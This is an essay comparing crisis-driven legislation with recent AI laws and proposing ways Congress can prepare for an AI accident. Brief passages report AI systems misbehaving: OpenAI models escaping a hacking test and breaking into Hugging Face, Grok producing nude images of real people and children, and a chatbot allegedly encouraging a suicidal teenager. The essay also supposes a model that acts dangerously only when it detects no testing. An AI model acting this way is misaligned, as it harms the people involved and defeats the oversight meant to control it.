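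Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991 took a long time to correct, even though a British government can usually pass any bill it likes. Ministers did not want to look soft on dangerous dogs. Parliament gave courts discretion to spare a dog in 1997, after cases such as that of Dempsey, a pit bull whose owner fought for three years to save her. It didn't extend the general offence of having a dog dangerously out of control to private homes until 2014. After a rise in fatal attacks, many by a type called the XL Bully, the government added that type to the banned list in 2023. It was probably more likely to use the same remedy again because adding a type to the list was easy.

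### Comparing the four laws

| Law | Did it address the cause? | Benefits and costs | How long has it lasted? | Who corrected it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US drug law, 1938 | Yes | Large benefits, disputed costs from later amendments | 88 years | Congress, many times |
| Oil Pollution Act, 1990 | Yes for tankers, poorly for drilling | Probably much less oil spilled, double hulls expensive | 36 years | Officials, slowly |
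| Dangerous Dogs Act, 1991 | Mostly no | Little sign of fewer bites | 35 years | Parliament, slowly |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, 2002 | Auditor oversight yes, some other rules no | Costs fell, net effect unclear | 24 years | Officials, then Congress |

All four laws are still in force, so durability doesn't distinguish them. Public opinion of a long-lived law can also change. Romano's example of a crisis law that was hard to undo was the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banking from much of the securities business. Congress took more than 60 years to repeal it. Romano wrote in 2005 that people widely recognised the harm it had done, but after the 2008 financial crisis many politicians wanted to bring it back.

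Governments respond to crises in different ways. *Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Balleisen, Bennear, Krawiec and Wiener, compares what the United States, Europe and Japan did after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Some governments wrote strict new rules, others reorganised their agencies, and some did little. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, for example, Germany decided to close its nuclear plants, while France kept most of its own running. The response depended heavily on a country's existing institutions and on how people came to explain the disaster. This variation weakens any general claim that crisis laws are bad, but it gives no reason to expect good ones.

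### The laws that never passed

Even a large sample of crisis laws wouldn't show whether legislatures do better in calm times, because they often pass no comparable laws then. Romano cites the historian Stuart Banner's finding that British and American legislators of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries regulated securities markets only after prices fell. If so, there are no calm-time securities laws from that period to compare with the hurried ones. Without a flawed law after a crash, the old rules would usually have stayed in place.

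Suppose a legislature considers 100 proposals in calm times and passes only 10, because opponents can block anything contentious. Eight of the 10 turn out well. In a crisis it considers another 100 and passes 30, and 18 of those turn out well. Each good law does 10 points of good and each bad one does 5 points of harm.

| | Passed | Good laws | Bad laws | Share that turn out well | Total benefit |
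| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calm times | 10 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 70 |
| Crisis | 30 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 120 |

The crisis laws fail twice as often, which critics would notice, but the country gains more from them. It would gain less only if a bad law did more harm than a good law does good. These numbers are invented, and a bad law that nobody can repeal might well do that much harm. But the example shows why the average quality of crisis laws isn't enough to decide whether a legislature should pass them.

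Crisis laws also look better than they are because lawmakers usually act after an exceptionally bad year, and the next year is likely to be better whatever they do. The spill figures therefore need to cover several years on each side of the Oil Pollution Act, and they look less impressive without the *Exxon Valdez*.

Legislatures don't always debate laws carefully in calm times either. In December 2000, with no scandal over derivatives in the news, Congress exempted most privately traded derivatives from regulation through a law attached to a huge spending bill. Eight years later the insurer AIG needed a government rescue after selling such contracts on mortgage debt. Economists disagree about how much the exemption contributed, but few members of Congress could have read the text closely before they voted.

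### What separated the good laws from the bad

The clearest difference is whether lawmakers knew what had caused the harm. Massengill had clearly sold an untested solvent, and a safety test would have revealed the danger. The Bradford attack could have been caused by the type of dog, its owner or its training, and ministers chose the explanation that was easiest to write into law. The cause of an AI accident could be just as hard to identify.

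A proposal's age matters less than whether people with reasons to oppose it have had a chance to find its faults. Romano's "recycled ideas" had circulated for years, and research had already cast doubt on some of them. The safety rule of 1938 was newer, but it was added to a bill that food companies, drug makers and reformers had argued over for almost five years. The Oil Pollution Act also came out of a long dispute, and the House and Senate negotiated for more than a year after the spill. The British dogs bill had no comparable period of criticism.

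Laws also did better when they left details to an agency that could revise them with experience. The PCAOB cut the cost of the internal-control rules within three years of writing them, while the four rules Romano examined were written into the statute and were much harder to adjust. The FDA could keep demanding evidence on thalidomide because the 1938 Act didn't specify every test. But an agency may neglect a delegated task, as happened with the limit for offshore drilling, or loosen a rule that was working because it has grown close to its industry.

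Four well-known laws can't prove that these conditions cause good results, since lawmakers may take more care over some problems than others. But the conditions help explain why one part of a law can succeed while another fails. Sarbanes-Oxley's new board for auditors addressed a failure that nobody seriously denied, and it could revise its own standards. The law's ban on loans to executives had neither advantage, and the Senate added it without debate.

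## How good are the AI rules that scandals have produced so far?

The AI rules that lawmakers have passed after scandals are narrow and mostly sensible, but it is too early to tell how well they work. The main examples are the US TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images, the EU's ban on apps that turn ordinary photos of people into nude ones, and California's SB 243 on companion chatbots. They should meet the same standards as older crisis laws, which are to address the cause of the harm, do enough good to justify their costs, last, and be correctable. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is a useful comparison because no scandal prompted it.

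### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

In October 2023 a student in Aledo, Texas, used an AI app to make fake nude images of girls at his high school and shared them on Snapchat. The family of one girl, then 14, spent about nine months trying to get the images removed, and succeeded only after Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted Snapchat. Cruz introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2024, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). The Senate passed it that December, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. The House passed a new version 409 to 2 in April 2025, and Trump signed it on May 19, about 19 months after the images appeared.

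The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. It also requires platforms to delete a reported image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. According to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026), platforms had a year to prepare, and the FTC can now seek up to $53,088 per violation.

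Hardly anyone in Congress had a reason to block the bill. The victims were easy to sympathise with, large platforms such as Meta and Google supported it, and the first lady campaigned for it.

Free-speech groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation raised the main objections, which concerned the 48-hour rule. A platform risks a penalty if it leaves up an illegal image, but the Act protects it if it removes a lawful one in good faith. If the FTC punished every violation, ignoring a report with only a 1% chance of being valid would cost a platform about $531 on average. A large company can pay someone much less to check the report, but a small forum may delete the image without checking. The Act gives the person who posted the image no right to appeal and sets no specific penalty for false reports, so people could use false reports to remove lawful pornography or news photos.

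The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a victims' group that had campaigned for years to make publishing such images a crime, also opposed the removal rule because it feared misuse and selective enforcement. Trump added to these worries in March 2025 when he told Congress that he would use the law himself.

The FTC began enforcing the removal rule on May 19, 2026. The week before, it had sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and X, and it then warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools. In September the agency was still asking victims to report platforms that ignored their requests (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). It doesn't appear to have sued or fined a platform under the Act by early December. Critics' fears of mass deletion also remain untested, because the Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests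 they receive or how many images they wrongly remove.

The Act also addresses the spread of these images more than their creation. The FTC told the 12 companies that they seemed to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request removal. A company could apparently fix that by adding a form to its website and keep selling the tool.

### The EU's ban on nudification apps

The EU banned the nudification tools themselves. These apps had caused scandals in Europe for years, including one in Spain in 2023, but Grok, the chatbot in Elon Musk's social network X, drew the most public attention, according to Köver (2026) in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could tell Grok to undress people in photos, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a campaign group's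 estimate of at least 23,000 sexual images of children.

The ban became law about six months later, partly because a suitable bill was already under way. The European Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus before the worst of the Grok scandal, and the European Parliament added the nudification ban in March 2026. The EU had to pass the package before the old August deadline for high-risk systems, which helped the ban pass, much as attaching a measure to a must-pass bill does in the US.

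Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), companies can't offer an AI system in the EU that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers sexual abuse material involving children. It applies to a system in either of two cases:

- The system's purpose is to make such images.
- Ordinary users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from the system without major technical changes, and the company hasn't taken adequate measures to prevent this.

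The second case can cover a general chatbot like Grok. Companies can meet the standard with measures such as filtering prompts and outputs, provided they keep up with the state of the art. The regulation does not cover cartoons, medical uses or nude images of people who don't exist. For a large company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the human-rights group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) supported the ban but raised a concern about open-source models, which anyone can download and change. They argued that developers who had installed reasonable safeguards shouldn't be liable when somebody else removed them. The final rules largely match this position. According to Köver, a person who strips the safeguards from an open model counts as the maker of a new system and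 is liable for it.

Careful drafting also matters for free speech. In July 2026 xAI, the company behind Grok, sued to block Minnesota's ban on nudification technology. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemned Grok's behaviour but thought the state's law was far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. American courts protect speech more strongly than European ones, so even a law as narrow as the EU's might run into constitutional problems in the United States.

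The EU ban on nudification apps has applied since December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). That day, nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy, Mantzarlis reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026). The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. In a test that submitted a realistic AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites, no site rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude version for free.

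Those results suggest the safeguards are poor, but they don't prove the sites broke the law. The testers used an invented person to avoid undressing a real one without consent, and the ban doesn't cover images of people who don't exist. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need either full access to how the sites process photos or a legal way to test them with real photos donated by volunteers.

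The authorities weren't fully ready either. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until January 8, 2027. Austria had not named an authority to enforce the ban, according to a press release from the Austrian Greens (2026). Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European headquarters, had set up its AI office only five months earlier, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One of the ten sites did appear to have closed. Three days are too few to judge a ban, and the delay may reflect national governments more than the ban's text.

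Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or just better enforcement of an existing one. The Digital Services Act already required large platforms such as X to assess and reduce serious risks, which should have helped prevent the Grok scandal. The Commission also used that law, not the new ban, for its first step on December 2, when it asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their services. But the Digital Services Act mainly covers how platforms spread content, so it does little about a small website that makes an image and sends it to one customer. The new ban covers such websites, but it still has to be enforced.

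### California's SB 243

The causes are harder to identify when a teenager dies after long conversations with a chatbot. In January 2025, three months after a Florida mother sued Character.AI over her son's suicide, California legislators introduced SB 243. While they were debating it, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI over his death. Governor Newsom signed the bill on October 13, 2025, about a year after the Florida lawsuit, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

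SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, for example by keeping up a relationship over many conversations (Feinstein and Floyd, *SB 243*, 2025). Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a procedure to prevent content about suicide or self-harm and to refer users at risk to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break and take reasonable measures against sexual content. According to the law firm ZwillGen, people harmed by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

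Business lawyers objected that SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot could cover ordinary assistants, such as a hotel's virtual concierge that guests enjoy talking to, an example from the law firm Crowell & Moring. Some child-safety advocates thought the bill was too weak. The advocacy group Common Sense Media withdrew its support after legislators weakened it. Legislators had dropped a ban on unpredictable rewards that keep users talking, which arguably addressed the cause of unhealthy attachment more directly than a reminder every three hours. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the day he signed SB 243.

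The case against OpenAI also suggests that referrals alone may not be enough. OpenAI says ChatGPT told the boy to seek help more than 100 times. His parents say it also encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. If both accounts are true, a rule that stops harmful replies matters much more than one that adds a hotline number. SB 243 requires both, but it lets operators design the procedure.

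There is little evidence about SB 243's effects, because operators don't have to send their first annual reports to California's Office of Suicide Prevention until July 2027. Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats in November 2025, which goes further than the law requires. But the company was also facing lawsuits and an FTC inquiry, so the law may have had little to do with it. Legislators in seven other states had already introduced similar bills by January 2026, according to *AI chatbots face rising legal and legislative scrutiny* (2026). California's legislature has also considered a bill to strengthen SB 243's protections against sexual content.

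### Colorado's law without a scandal

No scandal prompted Colorado's AI Act, which passed in May 2024. It was meant to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and other important matters. Developers and users of these systems had to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, assess the systems' effects every year, and let people correct errors and appeal decisions (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026).

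Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. They failed to agree in the 2025 regular session, and in a special session that summer they only postponed the law to June 30, 2026. In April 2026 xAI challenged it in federal court, and the US Justice Department joined the case. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law while legislators prepared a replacement. Polis signed the replacement on May 14, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

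The new law is due to take effect in January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. It retains the duties to inform people about automated decisions and to keep records, but drops the general duty of care and the annual assessments. A bipartisan committee had recommended the changes, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The privacy group EPIC (2026) objected that the rewrite removed many important safety and testing requirements. Colorado corrected its law before companies had to bear the full cost, but nobody learned whether the original rules would have reduced discrimination.

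Colorado's law was also less carefully prepared than its calm origins suggest. Legislators passed it at the end of the session, four weeks after introducing it, which left much of the serious debate until afterwards. It put costs on employers, lenders, hospitals and software companies at once, while the people it protected might never learn that an algorithm had treated them unfairly. Nudification sites have far fewer defenders than these industries. A law's survival may therefore depend more on the number and strength of its opponents than on whether a scandal preceded it.

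### The four laws compared

| | TAKE IT DOWN Act | EU nudification ban | California SB 243 | Colorado AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event | Fake nude images at a Texas school | Grok images | Teenagers' deaths | None |
| Time to enactment | 19 months after the images | About 6 months after the scandal | 12 months after the first lawsuit | 5 weeks after introduction |
| Does it address the cause? | Partly, since it covers publication but not creation | Yes | Partly, and the cause is disputed | Yes, in the original version |
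| Benefits and costs | Faster removal, but a risk to lawful posts | Large possible benefit, little cost to lawful tools | Probably cheap, effect unknown | Never tested |
| Has it lasted? | Platform duties in force since May 2026 | In force since December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Replaced before it took effect |
| Has anyone corrected it? | No | Too early, but the list of bans is under regular review | Legislators have considered a stronger version | Yes, after two years of dispute |

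Three scandal laws and one calm law are far too few for a general conclusion. The oldest company duty in the first three columns has applied for only 11 months, so the survival of these duties means little. Colorado's law may not be typical of calm laws. California's SB 53 on frontier models also followed no disaster, but it has stayed in force and legislators have added to it.

### Would such laws work for frontier models?

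The three scandal laws target harms that people already recognised, with identifiable victims. Nobody doubted what Grok had done, because the images were public. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act with two dissenting votes in the House, but the same Congress passed nothing after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, where the harm was technical and the victim was a company. People could also dispute the cause of an AI accident for months, as in the earlier power grid example.

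Part of the EU ban could be adapted to frontier models. It defines what a system must not do and expects safeguards to keep up with the state of the art, so it should stay useful longer than a threshold based on computing power. Legislators could write a similar rule about models that give useful help with biological weapons. But regulators already struggle to test nudification sites, where anyone can see whether the safeguards failed. Testing for help with weapons would require specialists and secret information, and the tests could be dangerous.

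The ban also depends on outcomes that users can reproduce. This works for an app that makes fake nude images of people on request, but much less well for loss of control over an AI model, because the model might behave dangerously only once in 100,000 runs, or only when it detects no signs of testing.

It would also be very hard to learn whether a law prevents rare disasters. Millions of people visit nudification sites every month, so officials could see within a year whether the ban had reduced the traffic. But suppose a certain kind of AI disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, and a good law cuts that to 1%. The chance of ten years without a disaster would be 82% without the law and 90% with it. Ten quiet years would therefore be weak evidence that the law had helped, and companies could cite them to argue that it was unnecessary.

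Removing an image within 48 hours still helps the person in it, but people can't undo the release of a dangerous pathogen. Legislatures also had several smaller nudification scandals to learn from before the Grok scandal. Frontier AI may produce similar early warnings, and the Hugging Face breach was probably one, but a severe accident could happen before lawmakers act on any of them.

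## What can a legislature do before a crisis to get a better law out of it?

A legislature can prepare for an AI crisis even when it is too divided to pass an AI law. The table lists who must agree before each kind of preparation can start in the US Congress.

| Preparation | Who has to agree |
| --- | --- |
| Draft and test a bill | Any member, committee or party group |
| Hire experts | One committee, within its budget, or both chambers and the president for a new office |
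| Put one committee in charge of AI | One chamber, but with 60 votes in the Senate if opponents filibuster |
| Create an accident investigator | Both chambers and the president |
| Let an agency update definitions | Both chambers and the president |
| Add an expiry date or a review | Whoever negotiates the bill that contains it |

### Writing and testing a bill in advance

In October 2016 Britain rehearsed a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. The exercise exposed gaps in the government's legal powers, so officials drafted a pandemic flu bill and kept it ready. They adapted that draft when COVID-19 arrived, which is partly why Parliament could pass its emergency coronavirus law so quickly.

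The draft made the law quicker to pass, but the law suited the crisis poorly. Officials had planned for flu, and the government ordered the English lockdown under a 1984 law instead of the new Act. Police misused the Act's powers over people who might be infectious. When prosecutors reviewed the first year's charges under those powers, they found that every one was wrong.

A rehearsal can also test a bill's wording. If California's legislators had asked in 2025 what SB 53 would require when a model broke out of a hacking test and attacked another company, they would have found that it didn't require a report. They learned this only after the Hugging Face breach. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) describes a Cruz bill that would test rules differently, by letting companies request two-year waivers from some federal regulations. But there are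 hardly any federal rules on frontier models to waive.

Industries can have proposals ready too. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) describes how about 300 insurance companies formed a coalition in the 1980s to ask for federal help with losses from natural disasters. Bills to provide it failed repeatedly in the 1990s. After the September 11 attacks, insurers asked for something very similar for terrorism, telling Congress that this risk was unlike the natural disasters they could insure. They got it in November 2002, although more than a dozen firms were already selling terrorism insurance by that April. AI companies could likewise have a preemption proposal ready and push for it after a crisis.

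A party can prepare a bill without the other side. House Democrats set up their own AI commission in December 2025, whose leaders include Ted Lieu, according to Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025). Its members will soon be in the majority. But a draft written only by Democrats may lack the agreement of the people who could block it, as the bills that stalled in September 2026 did.

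### Experts who work for the legislature

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study new technologies for its committees. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw it. The office's 1983 review of lie detectors found little scientific support for using them to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from doing so. The review was probably only one reason for the ban, since unions had also campaigned for it.

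The Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 reports for Congress, but a full study often took more than a year, and some Republicans thought the office favoured Democrats. After Republicans won both chambers, Congress stopped funding it in 1995, when it cost about $22 million a year. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the office, so it could reopen it by funding it in a spending bill. House appropriators proposed $6 million for this in 2019, but the final law left the money out.

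A committee can hire a few people now who follow AI models continuously and could explain an accident within days, though AI companies pay far more. Committees would need that expertise because a year-long study would be little use in the weeks after an accident. Some senators from both parties also want a federal commission on AI ethics to advise Congress, which would require a new law. Experts called the idea a good step but incomplete, according to News From The States' *Bipartisan US Senate proposal on AI ethics panel good step but incomplete* (2026).

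### One committee for AI

In 2004 the 9/11 Commission found that leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security answered to 88 congressional committees and subcommittees. It advised each chamber to make one committee chiefly responsible for overseeing the department. The House made its homeland security committee permanent in 2005, but older committees kept much of their authority, and the Senate left several of the department's agencies with other committees. Later counts, some of which included informal caucuses, exceeded 100.

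Congress never passed a general law updating the department's powers in the 20 years after creating it. Divided oversight may be one reason, though the parties also disagreed bitterly about immigration. But a committee that holds most of the power over an industry can grow sympathetic to it, as the joint committee on nuclear energy did.

Several Democratic senators want a select committee on AI. Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked Senate leaders in September 2026 to create one at the start of the next Congress. Both parties would share its membership and leadership, and it would have subpoena power and recommend legislation (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar call (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

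After the election, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado raised the idea of a select committee on AI with Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen during the contest for majority leader. In the letter (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026), he argued that the committee could "complement" existing ones. Senate Democrats were still debating how best to move quickly, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

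Hickenlooper had good reason to reassure the existing committees, because their chairs could lose their claims to future AI bills. When Speaker Nancy Pelosi proposed a House select committee on climate change in 2007, John Dingell, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, said such panels were as useful as "feathers on a fish". Pelosi got her committee, but it had no power to write bills, and the 2009 climate bill went through Energy and Commerce. Gallego's committee would apparently face a similar limit, so a hostile chair of an existing committee could ignore its recommendations. Gallego's committee could still gather evidence and teach a group of senators about AI.

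The Senate can create a select committee without the House or the president, but opponents can filibuster the resolution, and ending a filibuster takes 60 votes. Hickenlooper thought Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats, which would still leave them needing four Republicans. The House can create its own select committee by a simple majority. In May 2021 a bill for an independent commission on the January 6 attack failed in the Senate with 54 votes, and a month later the House set up a select committee instead.

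### An accident investigator

According to *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026), Hickenlooper wants Democrats to regulate frontier models like nuclear weapons and aeroplanes. Aviation has an independent investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which also covers other kinds of transport. No more than three of its five members can belong to one party. Airlines must notify it immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents, and it can demand evidence. It can't fine companies or write rules, and nobody can use its conclusions in a lawsuit for damages, so companies have less reason to hide their mistakes.

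The National Transportation Safety Board's work on train collisions shows how an investigator can improve a law passed after a crisis. After two commuter trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the board recommended systems that stop a train automatically when the driver fails to. Railways resisted the cost for decades. In September 2008 a driver who had been texting ran a red signal near Los Angeles, and 25 people died. Congress was already working on a rail safety bill, and 34 days after the crash the president signed a law that required such systems on many main lines.

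Congress had a proposal that directly addressed the cause, but it came from the NTSB, which doesn't have to weigh costs against benefits. The Federal Railroad Administration estimated that the systems would cost about 20 times as much as the accidents they would prevent. Congress extended the deadline, and railways didn't finish installing the systems until 2020.

Incident reports don't help if nobody studies them. In January 2025 a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found that existing data recorded 15,214 occasions since late 2021 when aeroplanes and helicopters came worryingly close near that airport, but officials had not acted on this warning.

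An AI investigator would need similar powers and a rule requiring companies to keep records of what their models did, like those on an aircraft's flight recorder. The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face breach depended on what OpenAI agreed to show them. Investigators might also need to run the model again, which they can't do if the company has deleted it.

A body like this created by executive order would be quicker to set up but easier to dismantle. The Biden administration set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to study major hacks. The board had no power to compel evidence, though its 2024 report on a breach at Microsoft was harshly critical. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese attacks on American phone companies.

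Congressional committees can fill part of the gap from January 2027, when Democrats gain the power to issue subpoenas in both chambers. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers plan to investigate, including one plan concerning the chipmaker Nvidia and possible corruption at the Commerce Department. Such inquiries may be worthwhile, but a party that investigates its opponents' administration will find it harder to produce an account of an accident that both parties accept.

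### Definitions that an agency can update

Drug law has a problem similar to that of AI thresholds. Congress and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) ban particular substances, and chemists get around the bans by altering a molecule slightly. In 1984 Congress therefore let the government temporarily ban a new drug that poses an imminent hazard. A temporary ban now lasts two years and can be extended for one more, and officials must give notice before imposing it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld this power in 1991.

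In 2018 the DEA used its emergency scheduling power to ban a whole class of chemical relatives of the opioid fentanyl. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that police encounters with these substances fell from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in the next two years. But many people kept dying from ordinary fentanyl, which was already illegal, and dealers also turned to opioids outside the class.

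Congress extended the fentanyl order repeatedly and made it permanent in 2025. A similar power for AI could let an official change a computing threshold by up to a factor of ten, in either direction, for two years. Companies would know the limits of any change, and Congress would decide whether to make it permanent. But a gridlocked Congress would have to grant the power first, and if it later failed to confirm a useful update, the old threshold would return.

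### Laws that expire

Gersen argues that sunset clauses suit newly recognised risks. Lawmakers often can't resist public pressure to act, but they can avoid making permanent commitments before they know much. Lobbyists also have an incentive to be honest if they must return to the same legislators in three years. Support for sunset clauses goes back to the first Congress, where Elbridge Gerry argued that without an expiry date the president or a single chamber could block a law's repeal.

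The best-known modern example is the Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the September 11 attacks. About half of its surveillance powers were due to expire in 2005. In 2006 Congress made most of them permanent but kept expiry dates on three of the most disputed powers, which covered wiretaps that follow a suspect between phones, orders for business records, and, since 2004, surveillance of foreign terrorism suspects with no known group. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists eight extensions.

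| Congress acted | New expiry date | Main change to the powers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2005 | February 2006 | None |
| March 2006 | December 2009 | Stricter test for business records, and a right to challenge orders |
| December 2009 | February 2010 | None |
| February 2010 | February 2011 | None |
| February 2011 | May 2011 | None |
| May 2011 | June 2015 | None |
| June 2015 | December 2019 | End of bulk collection of phone records |
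| Late 2019 | March 2020 | None |

Six of the eight extensions changed nothing important. From 2006 the government used the business-records power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, but the public didn't know this until Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. Reviewing a law on a fixed date is of little use if the reviewers don't know how officials use it.

The expiry date did help once the facts were public, because opponents could not keep the old programme past that date by blocking reform. In November 2014 a bill to end bulk collection won 58 votes in the Senate, two short of the 60 it needed. In June 2015, the day after the powers expired, the Senate passed a revised version by 67 to 32.

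In 2020 the deadline did not produce a law. The House passed a renewal without committee markup or floor amendments, according to the EFF, a digital-rights group. After two Republican senators, Rand Paul and Mike Lee, threatened a filibuster, the Senate instead approved a 77-day extension, according to *What Happened to FISA Reform?* (Taylor 2020). The House never passed the extension, and the two chambers never reconciled their longer bills. The law went back to its October 2001 wording, except for investigations that had already begun.

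Gersen gives temporary terrorism laws a "somewhat mixed review", and Kysar (2011) doubts that sunset clauses usually give lawmakers better information or flexibility. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013) summarises Roberta Romano's proposal to combine a sunset clause with a dedicated review. That combination would give lawmakers better information, especially if the reviewers could demand evidence.

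A review wouldn't remove the bias that a sunset can create. In the earlier example with a president hostile to regulation, a disaster led a 100-member Senate to raise a law's strictness from 30 to 55. If that law expired, policy would fall back to 30, and senator 34 would accept no replacement stricter than 37. Congress could instead keep the law in force and guarantee a vote, without a filibuster, on any changes the reviewers recommend.

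Whether a law is renewed when it expires also depends on who is organised to push for it. Congress renewed the terrorism insurance programme four times between 2005 and 2019, and insurers and property owners asked for it each time. The 1994 ban on certain assault weapons expired in 2004 despite proposals to keep it. Safety rules for frontier models would probably lapse as the weapons ban did, because a few companies would pay for them while the benefits would be spread across the public. An expiry date therefore makes more sense for an override of state AI laws, which those companies would fight to renew, than for a safety rule such as a duty to report accidents.
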